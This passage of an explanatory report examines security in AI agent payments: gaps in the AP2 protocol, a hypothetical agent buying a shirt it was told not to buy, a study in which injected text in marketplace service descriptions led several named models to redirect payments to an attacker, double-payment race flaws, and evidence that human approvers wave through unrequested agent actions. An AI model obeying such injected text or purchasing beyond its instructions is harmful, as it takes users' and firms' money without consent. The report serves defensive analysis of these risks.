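AP2 has a larger gap when several agents are involved. The specification says that one shopping agent could in principle delegate mandates to another, but leaves this outside its scope. It therefore doesn't define how an orchestrator would pass a user's authority to a payment agent, or how a merchant would check that delegation. Later versions may define both, since AP2's developers are continuing work on it in two working groups at FIDO, an industry body that sets authentication standards.

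### Whether the user wanted the purchase

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The purchase goes through because the agent holds an access token that still permits checkout, though the user may have approved it weeks earlier.

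AP2 should stop the simplest form of this mistake. The merchant has to receive a Checkout Mandate before completing the sale, and a user who only wanted to look at shirts would have no reason to sign one. But if the user had signed an open mandate for shirts under $30 and then told the agent in conversation to hold off, the mandate would still be valid, and the merchant would never see the later instruction.

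The criticism also applies to how a mandate is created. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and then writes the mandate's contents, but the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent misunderstands the request, or hostile text changes its plan, the error is already in the mandate when the user sees it, and the user's only protection is to notice it. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw, which may differ from what the user meant.

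Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts. For the shirt, the limits would include forbidding the agent to buy anything or to pass purchasing power to another agent. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record that links the customer's specific instructions to the resulting purchase. Such a record could help a customer win a dispute, but it would prevent the purchase only if somebody checked the purchase against the instructions before paying.

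### Agents that choose and pay other agents

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a study from Ariel University, counts 33 flaws in three systems in which agents can find services and pay for them: 14 in AP2, 11 in CoralOS and eight in Fetch.ai's uAgents. One of the CoralOS flaws combines three others.

Louck argues that the greater danger is in the protocols, because these flaws work whichever model an agent uses. The paper reports a 100% success rate wherever it measured them on running systems. That rate follows largely from the paper's definition of such a flaw as one that an attacker in the right position can exploit with certainty. The rate doesn't show how often attackers reach that position, which for some flaws means controlling a marketplace's server. Louck tested most of the CoralOS flaws on running software, but the evidence for AP2 comes almost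 entirely from analysis of its sample code.

Three of the 14 AP2 flaws appear only in the Python version of the code, and eight appear in both the Python and Go versions or in code they share. Louck attributes the other three to the specification, which does not enforce a user's email address, the freshness of a request or limits on the payee. The specification does tell verifiers to evaluate every limit in an open mandate, but this restricts the payee only if the mandate includes a payee limit and the software applies it.

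Some of these flaws undermine the requirement that an approval cover only one transaction. When two processes handled requests at the same time, a single authorization produced two payments in 30 to 57% of ordinary trials, depending on the delay between checking the authorization and marking it as used. Antipov reports that Louck notified Google and the developers of the other two systems on July 6, 2026, three weeks before the date on the paper.

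The study also tested whether models would follow hostile text in a marketplace's description of a payment service. The text directed the user's payment to an attacker. Louck ran 180 trials on each of eight models. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral redirected the payment in 99 to 100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro never did.

If the payment service accepts only destinations on an approved list, a model that follows injected text can't send a payment anywhere else. Louck notes that none of the three systems imposes such a list by default.

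Louck also built a layer of checks that sits between agents and payment services. In four of the five classes of protocol flaw, it stopped the attacks that used flaws it could address, and it raised no false alarms in 10,000 harmless requests. It cannot stop a model from treating a false description as true.

### Careless approval

People who must approve every action may stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, but this doesn't prove that they have stopped reading, because most of the requests may deserve approval. A better test is how often people approve requests they should reject.

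Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied this question with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them.

One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often participants approved an unrequested action when asked about it.

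| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions but only 40.3% of the unrequested ones, or about 32% without the harmless call to the airport. They spent only about eight seconds on each decision. Review of this quality is much better than no review, but a firm would not want to rely on it for a $40,000 payment.

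The standing rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. In the spending category, 31 of 35 participants chose "ask". When asked, 19 of the 31 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass. Even counting actions that a "never" rule blocked, the group stopped only 39.6% of unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action. These results call for some caution because Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group.

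The experiment used no real money, and the unrequested actions were plausible extras that some participants may have wanted. A finance director might examine a large invoice more closely, although a fraudulent invoice would also be designed to look legitimate. A session of 18 actions also doesn't show what happens after months of requests. The evidence on longer use is mostly testimony. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

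Frequent requests can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show a short command but not the code it will run, which is in another file. These reports concern files, not payments, but a payment approval screen that showed only an invoice number would have the same defect.

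Handing approval decisions to software does not remove the problem. In September 2026, *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that 31 of 89 covered flaws were still exploitable under the strictest automatic approval settings.

### Asking less often

The usual reply to the fatigue objection is to require human approval only for large or irreversible actions. If a firm pays 500 invoices a month and 20 of them exceed $10,000, the director in version B decides on 20 payments instead of 500. The threshold is also easy to enforce, because ordinary software can compare two numbers without judging how risky a payment looks.

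Coding agents also reduce approval requests by running in a sandbox that limits what their actions can affect. Anthropic reports that this cut these requests in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But a sandbox can't contain the effects of a payment, because the money leaves the firm.

The same paper considers risk-based screening, which would ask people to approve only dangerous actions. This is the only approach that promises both security and few requests, but the paper found no product using it as of May 2026. Claude Code's automated check is similar, but it blocks risky actions instead of referring them to a person.

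There is little evidence so far that people decide better when they see fewer requests. In Yan's experiment, the group with a screening model faced 10 requests instead of 18 yet approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, though the difference could be chance. More worryingly, seven of those 10 requests deserved a refusal, and participants approved nearly half of the seven. Cutting requests from 500 to 20 might have a larger effect than going from 18 to 10, but the experiment didn't test that.

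An approval threshold doesn't catch a series of small payments that add up to a large loss, so the payment service also needs a limit on the total. Some small actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, deserve review because they are hard to undo or make later fraud easier.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests changes to how people review, including deliberate friction to keep reviewers engaged, monitoring that flags low-quality approvals, and jobs that don't reward people for approving by default. A firm could, for instance, have the director type in the payment amount, or look into approvals that took two seconds. A better approval screen won't remove the incentive to approve if the director's main duty is to keep suppliers happy.

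### Binding rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive comes closest to legally requiring the conditions for a binding approval. For online payments, it requires authentication linked to a specific amount and payee, so that changing either invalidates the approval. These requirements have applied since September 14, 2019, according to *Introduction and Taxonomy*, an online guide to agent payments. Exemptions include one for some secure payment systems used only by businesses, so the requirements may not always apply to a firm's payment agent.

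In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorized transfers. It covers only consumers' accounts, so it would not help the firm in the invoice example. It also generally excludes transfers by someone the customer gave account access to, and it is unclear how this exclusion applies to an AI agent. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, expects that agent payments may expose more gaps in the Act.

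In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster questioned whether the law was clear enough about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, in remarks published under the title *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair.

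Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, is not yet law. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent, but it wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting the user's request to the final payment across different companies' systems.

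Banks can set their own limits without waiting for legislation. Four of the largest US banks now let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). These company policies apply only to those banks' customers.

### Advice from banks and security bodies

In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for AI shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they want each transaction to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for and authorised, and what happened before and after payment. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) adds that the banks plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure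 whenever an agent takes part in a transaction.

The banks have a commercial interest in these rules, since they handle the complaints when a purchase goes wrong and compete with technology companies for control of payments. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* advises banks to provide controls on consent, payee verification and auditability, and argues that the institution that provides these controls will win the market.

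Payee verification could prevent a bad payment that an audit trail would only help investigate afterwards. Security bodies put more weight on prevention, as in David C's advice to limit what a manipulated model can do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications that a person approve high-impact actions. It also advises developers to have the system that carries out an action check authorization, rather than let the model decide what is allowed, which is the difference between version B and version A.
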